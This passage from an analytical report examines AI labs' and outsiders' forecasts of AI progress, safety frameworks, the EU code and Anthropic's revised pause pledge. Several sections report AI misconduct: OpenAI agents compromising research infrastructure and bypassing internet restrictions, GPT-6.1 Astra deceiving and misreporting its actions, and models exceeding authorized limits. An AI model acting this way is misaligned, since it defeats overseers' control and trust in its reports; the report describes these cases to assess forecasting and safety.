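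OpenAI reached its date despite interrupting its own work. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as many chips as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. A forecast of how much training Astra would get could therefore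 have been badly wrong, even though a forecast of OpenAI's total training effort for August would have been almost right.

OpenAI's wording of the 2028 date has also changed. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* of an "internal belief" that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", alongside its own researchers. This is a weak forecast, since it concerns only what may happen, and a fraction of the research is less than the "true automated AI researcher" of the previous October. In the September post, OpenAI again described creating an automated researcher by March 2028, but also said that whether and how to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend on keeping human control and on democratic choices. The 2028 date is therefore a conditional target, and if OpenAI missed it because it slowed down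 for safety, the delay would not show that its researchers had misjudged the technology.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to write 90 per cent of code within three to six months and that it might write essentially all of it within twelve. The first prediction is about as clear as any a laboratory's head has made, because it has a number and a deadline, and "expects" implies that he thought it more likely than not. But it was mostly a forecast of other people's behaviour. Although Anthropic decides how good its models are, programmers in thousands of other companies decide whether to use them, so the thesis that deciders can't predict their own options hardly applies to it.

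Six months later the forecast looked wrong for code in general. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code and only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that companies put to use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but these estimates were far below the forecast. The head of one start-up told the same outlet that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 per cent of front-end code, the part of a program that users see.

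*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, charitably interpreted Amodei's forecast as being about his own company. The post responded to press reports, based on a later conversation of Amodei's, that AI now wrote 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. It argued that this was still not true seven months after the forecast. Under the charitable interpretation, the forecast is partly about Amodei's own management, because he can encourage his staff to write code with Claude and make it easier for them to do so.

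After a year, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged the forecast more favourably. The commentator had expected to ridicule it, but concluded that AI may well have generated 90 per cent or more of the lines of code written on 13 March 2026. He called the forecast facile, because people were using AI to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

AI can write most of a company's code without taking over any of the work its programmers did before. Suppose they wrote 1,000 lines a week before they had AI. If they still write 1,000, and AI writes another 9,000 for small tools they would never have bothered with, AI writes 90 per cent of the code but has taken over none of the old work. METR (2026) gives similar reasons why the volume of code at Anthropic may overstate how much AI helps its researchers. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as a person's for the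 same function. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that is worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as the code they wrote before. Under one set of assumptions, METR's model gave a speed-up for researchers of between 2.33 and 2.66 times. Anthropic had put the improvement in its research and development as a whole at "well short of" double, which METR considers compatible with a larger speed-up for researchers.

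According to the available estimates, the forecast had not come true by its first deadline. It may have become literally true a few months later, but not in the sense that listeners understood it. Anyone comparing forecasters has to decide whether the forecast was slightly late or substantially wrong.

### Powerful AI by 2027

Amodei had also predicted that what Anthropic calls powerful AI (roughly, systems that match leading human experts in most fields) would arrive in 2026 or 2027. An interviewer asked him early in 2026 whether he stood by that, according to an unofficial transcript published by Versolexis. He said it was always hard to know exactly when something would happen, but he didn't think the date would turn out to be "that far off". He expected models that were good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation, speeding up development further. He said some of his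 engineers no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what the model produced. He thought models "might be 6 to 12 months away" from doing most of that work, so this newer forecast can be checked by early 2027.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* disputes this prediction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the more common name for such systems.) Its author expects the prediction to be "clearly falsified" by the middle of 2027. He expects that by early 2027 AI will perhaps double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies and will succeed more often than not, without help, at tasks that would take a skilled engineer there a full working day.

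OpenAI's figures allow an early check on that last expectation. If over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved an intervention, then the agents succeeded unaided in fewer than half of all attempts, whatever their overall success rate. On those tasks, over the six months before September 2026, OpenAI's agents had therefore not reached the level that Redwood's author expected by early 2027. The check is rough because researchers may step in when they don't need to, and the six-month average hides any improvement near the end.

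The same post notes that Anthropic did not make clear how likely it thought its prediction was. Phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above one half, but the company's other statements suggest a lower one. If Anthropic's estimate was 0.3, a failed prediction in 2027 would be only slight evidence against that estimate.

Amodei has judged his own earlier expectations generously. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the technology had improved about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is wide for the three years they were discussing, and applied to a forecast of "2026 or 2027", it would cover any date from 2024 to 2029.

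### The model that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI's plan for GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of OpenAI's own decision. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had slowed that release to add safety tests after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach its "critical" threshold. At the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it the company's "most aligned model", meaning the one that kept closest to what its users and developers wanted. A new OpenAI test measured whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorized to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

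OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

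Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the model was in other ways an improvement, as it wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and gave up less easily. Jain described a trade-off between a model that respects its limits and one that keeps working when a task gets hard. This trade-off is probably why the regression was difficult to foresee. Anyone who extrapolated from the fall from 48 per cent to none would have expected staying within limits to be a solved problem, but the training that made the new model more persistent may have made it worse at stopping.

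OpenAI had also halted training on its most capable models the week before, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company told reporters that this was a separate case, so the cancellation did not simply result from the halt.

One cancellation doesn't show that the October date was a bad forecast. OpenAI published no probability, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that in early September the people responsible thought the model had a 0.85 chance of passing its tests, and a 0.95 chance of release if it passed. If they would never release a model that failed, its chance of release was 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81, and a single cancellation doesn't show that this was too high. The company had to foresee both how the model would behave and how strictly its own staff would judge that behaviour. An outsider who had seen every test result would still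 have had to guess the second. Under Levi's thesis, the company could forecast both in early September, because it expected to decide on release later. Once the results were in and Jain's colleagues were deciding what to do about them, only somebody else could forecast their decision.

Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, noted that OpenAI gave no new release date. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as the model for customers' hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI widened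 its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. It also reports that the model is the company's first public one with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If that is right, it is some evidence of progress towards the 2028 target.

The October forecast was wrong by 17 days if it is read as predicting a better Astra by the end of October, but it failed for good if it is read as predicting GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled. OpenAI hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for later ones, so the model it did release may share much of its training with GPT-6.1 Astra.

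The laboratories' statements, with the position in late November 2026, were these:

| Statement | Date made | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will write 90% of code in 3 to 6 months (Amodei) | March 2025 | Forecast | Missed, on outside estimates |
| AI might write essentially all code in 12 months (Amodei) | March 2025 | Forecast without a probability | Perhaps 90% by then, on one commentator's guess |
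| An AI research intern by September 2026 (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Target, called "plausible" | Met, by OpenAI's definition and measurements |
| "Small new discoveries" by 2026 (Altman) | October 2025 | Forecast | Came true, if one accepts OpenAI's claim that Astra helped solve open problems in mathematics |
| An automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI) | October 2025, reworded in 2026 | Target that depends on safety | Not yet due |
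| Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 (Amodei) | Before 2026, reaffirmed in 2026 | Forecast of unclear probability | Not yet due |
| Models may do most coding work in 6 to 12 months (Amodei) | Early 2026 | Forecast without a probability | Due by early 2027 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra out in October 2026 (OpenAI) | 2026 | Target | Cancelled by OpenAI |

### Outsiders who assume nobody slows down

AI Futures, a research group, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts by people outside the laboratories. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. Its members now forecast a milestone they call the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

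Their favourite method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the summer of 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

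The answer depends heavily on the inputs. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, though it thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A starting uplift of 1.04 and the same doubling time put the milestone 44 months away. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. A starting uplift of 4 and a doubling time of three and a half months put the milestone nine months away.

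The shorter doubling time also comes from Anthropic's employees. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, which the staff had begun to use, was above the long-term trend. They suspect that the staff overestimate how much AI helps them. But if people always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single answer. Even so, this leading outside forecast relies on a laboratory's staff to report their own uplift.

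The group also extrapolated from the length of task that models can complete and from the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date "independently", which made him somewhat more confident. However, he had guessed the inputs for each method himself. The group admits they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

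They also use judgement to adjust their model's forecasts, generally towards later dates. Eli Lifland recalled that an earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he had put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had thought of. He now thinks the later date looks better. Brendan Halstead lowered the current model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 per cent.

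All these dates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The group used to be unclear about this, because its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other slowdowns, while some of the authors explicitly assumed there would be none. Now they all assume none, because they think this is more informative than guessing how likely a slowdown is. Levi and Spohn's views would permit them to make that guess, since none of them decides whether to slow down. Their forecasts are nonetheless the kind that the strong thesis still allows a laboratory's directors to make.

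Forecasts that assume developers won't slow down are difficult to score if they do. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. If an Automated Coder arrives in 2031 after several more pauses, the forecasters can reply that their assumption failed. That would be fair only if somebody can estimate how long the pauses delayed it. Such an estimate is probably hard to make, because most of the chips OpenAI withdrew from Astra went straight to other models, according to its own figures.

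The group has graded *AI 2027* against events and judges that reality is moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and how they are combined. It calculates that at 75 per cent the Automated Coder would arrive in the middle of 2027. Kokotajlo thinks 60 per cent would mean early 2028. The group counts the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as a success and the section on the middle of the year as more of a miss. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one and giving priority to acquiring chips, which had not happened. The largest error was on public attention to AI, which did not rise in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. The group also estimates that AI speeds up research less than it had assumed when writing the scenario, so reality is behind on that measure partly because the scenario's starting point was too high.

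These authors are grading their own predictions, as OpenAI did, but they published the scenario in detail beforehand, so others can repeat the grading, and they say which predictions failed. However, the latest grading leaves out old predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, so its average reflects the scenario's current accuracy rather than its whole record.

### Intervals that can't all be right

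Most outsiders put much less effort into their forecasts. Late in 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the other entrants the best AI system would have beaten in a major programming contest. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed, years before the answers were due, that his readers were overconfident.

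Carlini's readers gave such narrow and scattered ranges on the programming question that no result could have fallen inside more than half of them. For example, a range of 40 to 60 and a range of 80 to 95 cannot both contain the result. If the readers had been as well calibrated as they claimed, nine in ten would have been right. Any of them could have guaranteed being right by answering "0 to 100". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought the technology a fad.

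Having no stake in the result is therefore not enough to make outsiders better forecasters. Carlini's readers were far too confident even though they weren't forecasting their own projects, where the planning fallacy gives a reason to expect optimism. He measured the width of their ranges, which doesn't show whether they expected too much or too little of AI.

### Tickets on a release

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, are supposed to combine what insiders and outsiders know into a single number. That number is harder to interpret when the event is a model release. For example, a contract might pay $1 if GPT-6.1 Astra came out by the end of October, and outsiders who saw how quickly OpenAI was releasing models might bid it up to 80 cents.

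Suppose an engineer has seen a model's test results, but nobody will ask for her opinion. She thinks the model has a 10% chance of being released, so she sells prediction-market contracts on its release at 80 cents. Her employer would presumably object, and the people she trades with would have reason to feel cheated. But her sales lower the price to reflect real information about the model, which makes the price a better forecast.

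Suppose the seller is a safety official whose recommendation will decide whether OpenAI releases the model. She sells 10,000 contracts at 80 cents. If OpenAI keeps the model back she makes $8,000, and if it releases the model she loses $2,000, so she now has a $10,000 incentive to recommend against release. The price falls and then proves accurate, but partly because she could determine the outcome. Spohn and Levi found this problem with bets on one's own options, and here it arises in a public market. Buying contracts instead would be more worrying, because it would give her an equal incentive to approve a model that had failed its tests.

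Other traders cannot tell the two sellers apart. An exchange that wanted prices to reflect traders' knowledge and not their motives would have to exclude the official, and perhaps her advisers, since a laboratory's decision can depend on people with no formal vote. Excluding every employee would be easier to enforce, but it would also remove the engineer's information. Under either rule, a regulator should give more weight to a low price if she knows that nobody who could cause the cancellation was trading.

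### Few forecasts of the same thing

The statements described here don't show whether the laboratories or the outsiders have forecast better, because the two groups have hardly ever forecast the same event by the same date. The clearest comparison is on powerful AI, which Amodei forecast for 2026 or 2027. The Redwood author expects that forecast to have clearly failed by the middle of 2027, and the outcome is not yet known. On AI-written code, Redwood's post judged the forecast after its deadline had passed, which is easier than making a forecast.

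The dates for OpenAI's automated researcher and Kokotajlo's Automated Coder both fall around the spring of 2028, but this agreement is largely accidental because the milestones and assumptions differ. Under OpenAI's June statement, AI need only do a significant fraction of the research, while the Automated Coder must be worth more to a company than all its human programmers. OpenAI's date also allows for stopping on safety grounds, while AI Futures assumes that nobody stops.

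The sample is also tiny. Only five of the eight statements in the table have reached their dates, and they come from two companies. A forecaster who is right eight times out of ten will still get at least two out of five wrong about a quarter of the time. The five are also statements that somebody thought worth reporting, not a random selection, and a plan that changes before anyone reports it leaves nothing to score. OpenAI's record would look better if the press had never learned of the October date for GPT-6.1 Astra.

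The laboratories had an incentive to attract attention with their forecasts as well as to make them accurate. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days from listing its shares. A forecast of rapid progress can attract investors, but it can also alarm regulators, so discounting every forecast by the same amount won't correct for salesmanship. Outsiders have incentives too. The members of AI Futures became known for a scenario of very fast progress, and a commentator who plans to mock a chief executive's forecast a year later benefits if it proves wrong.

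Private information makes laboratories' and outsiders' forecasts even harder to compare. When AI Futures bases a forecast on the uplift that Anthropic's staff report, the staff deserve part of the credit if the forecast proves right. OpenAI judged its research intern using logs that outsiders can't inspect, so they can't check its claim.

Finally, a developer can work to make its statement come true. Altman called the AI research intern "plausible" in October 2025, and OpenAI then made it the main aim of its research and devoted people and chips to it for eleven months. Its success shows mostly that the company could do what it had set out to do, at least as it came to define it, while an outsider who had made the same statement would have shown some skill at judging OpenAI.

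## Forecasts that safety policies and regulators ask of developers

Altman and Amodei chose which forecasts to make in public and how vaguely to word them. European regulators now ask developers for forecasts on specific questions, and the developers' safety policies contain other forecasts.

### A date for the next tier

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, offers AI developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code's chapter on the most advanced models must sort dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and include a tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also give "estimates of timelines" for when it foresees having a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. These estimates concern a model that will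 exist only if the company decides to build it. They may be "time ranges or probability distributions", and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a forecast might look like. One of its tiers covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. The company fills in the probability that it will pass its current tier within some number of months, and the dates by which it thinks that probability will have reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

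Signatories make other forecasts too. At least once a year, they review whether their safety measures suit the way they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. When they release a model, they describe the conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold. They also update their report on their most capable models every six months, unless they will release a more capable one within a month. If a company skipped an update in mid-September 2026 because it planned a release in early October, and then cancelled that release as OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have lost its exemption through its own decision.

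### Three ways to fill in the form

Suppose a laboratory's directors must submit their estimate for the hacking tier a week before they vote on a large training run. Their engineers think the chance of passing the tier is 0.5 within one year and 0.9 within two if the run goes ahead, and 0 and 0.2 if it doesn't. Privately, the directors would put the chance that they approve the run at 0.7, if they may assign a probability to their own decision at all.

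| Whose view the directors follow | What they write |
|---|---|
| Levi and Spohn | With the run, 50% within a year and 90% within two. Without it, 0% and 20%. |
| Hájek and Rabinowicz | 35% within a year and 69% within two. |
| Moran and Marušić | "We will order the run" and the engineers' figures for it, or "We haven't decided." |

The European AI Office, which receives these documents, would learn from the Levi-style answer how soon the tier could arrive and how much depends on the vote, but not how likely the run is. The code leaves room for a Levi-style answer, since the company could list the run among its assumptions or give a range of dates that covers both choices.

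The Office would have to estimate the missing 0.7 itself, and it may be badly placed to do so. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow developments at the frontier, and they recommended hiring a foresight unit.

The Office could later check the engineers' figures for whichever option the directors chose. But if the directors ordered a run of half the size, neither set of figures would apply. The Office could avoid this by asking for estimates at several amounts of computing power. METR suggests that developers run quick tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. Developers could also make a forecast for each doubling.

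Hájek's single set of figures is easier to compare with a forecast from an outsider or another company, but it is a poor guide to preparation. If the chance rises evenly during the second year, it reaches one half at about 17 months. With the run, it reaches one half at 12 months, and without the run, some time after 24. An Office that planned to have inspectors ready by month 17 would be five months late if the run went ahead, which is the more likely case. So even a regulator who thinks Levi was wrong should ask for the conditional figures too.

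One surprise would not discredit a set of probabilities, and the Office could judge their accuracy only roughly because there are so few developers. The drafters expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, each of which must analyse four listed risks. Fifteen companies would produce 60 estimates in each round. If the companies were well calibrated, in about six of those cases the model would pass a tier before the date by which its developer had put the chance at 10 per cent. Twenty such cases would suggest that developers expect danger later than it arrives, but the evidence would be weaker if one new training method had surprised all the companies at once.

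The Office could hold the directors to a statement of intention more directly, by asking whether they had ordered the run and, if not, why they had changed their minds. But the directors can intend only the run, not the model's hacking ability, so they would still need the engineers' figures. The code already makes this distinction in the report that accompanies a model, where a company describes the techniques it "intend[s] to use" over the next six months and how its future models "may differ" in capability. These statements are not promises, because the parties to the code accept that information about future developments is "subject to change".

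Joyce's position makes the form harder to interpret. He would also let the directors write 35 and 69 per cent, but the 0.7 behind those figures would describe a decision they had not finished making. The Office would need to know which kind of credence the company was reporting, and the form has no space to report this.

Most of these differences disappear once the directors have voted. If they have ordered the run, all three views allow 50 and 90 per cent, though the possibility that the directors will reconsider complicates this. A regulator could therefore avoid much of the philosophical dispute by asking for a new estimate whenever a company approves a run above a certain size. The code's yearly review could easily fall months before or after such a vote.

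The Office's use of the answer creates a harder problem. Signatories must take protective measures before they proceed if a model's risks are unacceptable or if they can reasonably foresee that the risks soon will be. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to forecast that the next tier is far away, but when it raises money, it has a reason to forecast that the tier is close. If it told investors to expect an automated researcher in 2028 but told the Office that its next tier for AI research was five years off, the Office could ask it to reconcile the two forecasts. Few others could, because companies send the Office the full document but publish at most a summary.

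### Safeguards that must come first

Some policies implicitly require a forecast. In METR's example, the developer must have protections against theft in place "before developing" a model that reaches the hacking tier. The developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so it has to predict what the training run will produce. This is the kind of forecast the head of training makes, and nobody in the dispute forbids it.

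OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 with the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from that September. Both companies rely mainly on testing models during development, but they still need to predict whether a model could cross a threshold before the next round of tests. OpenAI acted on such a prediction when it restricted work on Astra in August 2026.

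Anthropic's own expectations can trigger a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company will treat AI research as dangerously automated if, among other things, it observes "or expect[s]" a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by about 81.

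How fast Anthropic's models improve depends partly on what Anthropic spends, so forecasting that progress also means forecasting its own conduct. On Levi's view, directors choosing next year's budget could say only how much progress they would expect under each budget. They could also choose a smaller budget to stay below the threshold and then honestly forecast slower progress. In that case the threshold would have served its purpose by restraining their spending.

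### What counts as failure

A company may describe the same safeguard in ways that commit it to quite different things. Suppose it is working on security strong enough to keep a foreign government from stealing its models, and that security is not ready by June.

| What the company said in January | Kind of statement | What the missing safeguard means in June |
|---|---|---|
| "We will probably have it by June." | Forecast | The company's judgement may have been poor, depending on how confident it was. |
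| "We aim to have it by June." | Target | The company missed its aim, though it may have believed nothing false. |
| "We won't train a larger model until we have it." | Commitment | Nothing has gone wrong unless the company has trained a larger model. |

If the company instead started training a larger model in April and finished the safeguard in May, it would meet its forecast and its target but break its commitment. A regulator who checked only whether the safeguard existed by June would miss the breach.

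The statements also differ in how a company may properly revise them. It should change a forecast when the evidence changes, and would be at fault if it kept quiet about the change. It can move a target if it admits doing so. But a commitment is useful to other people because the company can't drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Anthropic's policy contains all three kinds. On chemical and biological weapons, the company commits to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections. It "expect[s] to continuously meet" its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. This is a forecast partly of its own work and partly of other people's. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving safety, sets goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic promises to grade its progress on them openly.

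In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on whether changing how it keeps data would improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects. Starting a project and writing a report are almost entirely up to the company, in Marušić's sense, so achieving these goals is weak evidence of how well Anthropic foresees technical results. The projects are supposed to find ways to secure models against the world's best-resourced attackers, and grading Anthropic on whether they do would be more informative.

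### The pledge to pause

Anthropic has changed its best-known commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company first made this commitment in September 2023, and it applied whatever other developers did. Anthropic could keep it by waiting until the safeguards were ready, without having to forecast when that would be.

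Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

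Anthropic argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would become less able to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic granted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up a commitment about its own conduct based on a forecast of what its rivals would do.

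GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organization that studies AI governance, gives the change qualified support. GovAI would rather a company admitted its limits than kept a pledge it wasn't going to honour. This defence adds a second forecast, that Anthropic would have broken its pledge. On Levi's view, the company could make that forecast, because whether to pause was a later choice. But Anthropic was also choosing whether to keep the pledge, and dropping it removed one of its main reasons to pause. Like Marušić's smoker, a company that gives up a resolution because it will probably fail to keep it makes that failure more likely.

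D'Cruz and Kalef's argument about promises supports GovAI, since a promise invites others to rely on it and a company shouldn't make one it expects to break. Their argument also shows how the change harmed people who had relied on the old policy. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Strictly, Anthropic withdrew its commitment rather than breaching it, since changing the policy did not mean training a dangerous model without safeguards. That distinction would be little comfort to an engineer who had joined the company because of the pledge. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and a company that withdraws it because that time seems to be approaching has kept it only while it was easy to keep.

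Anthropic retained a conditional commitment to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A regulator could check compliance if somebody established what the others were doing. But suppose two laboratories each promise to pause if they are confident that the other will. They keep their promises if both pause, and also if neither does because neither was confident. An outsider therefore can't predict from the promises whether they will pause. For both to pause, one would have to go first, or someone both trust would have to tell each what the other was doing.

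### Choices described as events

Critics often complain that AI developers talk about their own choices as though these were bound to happen. The strongest form of the complaint doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong. Suppose the head of a laboratory says that AI will do most office work by 2028, without mentioning that his company has decided to spend billions to bring this about. People who believe him ask how to prepare for the change, not whether his company should continue. Investors put in money and rivals hurry, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. He then points to the rivals' speed as his reason for not slowing down.

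The head of the laboratory can't answer this complaint by pointing to an accurate record, because the process works better the more accurate his forecasts are. The complaint also doesn't depend on Levi's thesis. On Levi's view, he shouldn't use an unconditional forecast of what he is still deciding. On Hájek's view, he may have such a forecast, but it doesn't excuse him from justifying the choice. On Moran's view, the wording itself is suspect, because phrasing a decision as a prediction invites people to ask for his evidence when they are entitled to his reasons.

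Developers can reply that competition leaves each laboratory little choice. If three rivals will probably build a system whatever one laboratory does, its directors are describing what others will do, not hiding their own decision, when they say that the system is coming. Pausing alone may achieve little or even do harm. Anthropic makes this serious argument for changing its pledge.

The reply shows that pausing alone may be costly and ineffective, which is different from being impossible. Anthropic uses "cannot" for both. It can't guarantee that attackers will never get round its safeguards, because that depends on the attackers. But it could commit to pausing alone, and it did so for more than two years. "We will not commit to this alone, because we think it would make the world less safe" would have been more exact and would have invited readers to judge the reason. The policy does give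 that reason at length, which a bare prediction would not.

The reply also relies on a forecast that rivals won't respond, and some evidence against that forecast soon appeared. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to a report that month by the news agency ANI, he proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

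So at least one rival did respond to a unilateral step, though an easy one. Admitting evaluators is much easier for a laboratory than delaying a model, and neither pledge set a specific limit on the company's speed. The evaluators might still matter to the harder proposal, because laboratories that will slow down only if they are confident that the others are doing so need someone who can inspect all of them.

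If Amodei is right that developers can choose the pace, his own forecasts need to specify the pace they assume. Earlier in the year, he had reaffirmed that he expected powerful AI around 2026 or 2027. After the essay, readers can reasonably ask whether that date assumes that the laboratories slow down as he urges or carry on as before. AI Futures states such an assumption, and the European code requires signatories to state theirs when they estimate a date for the next tier. A chief executive could do the same by adding a phrase such as "if nobody slows down" to each date he gives in public.
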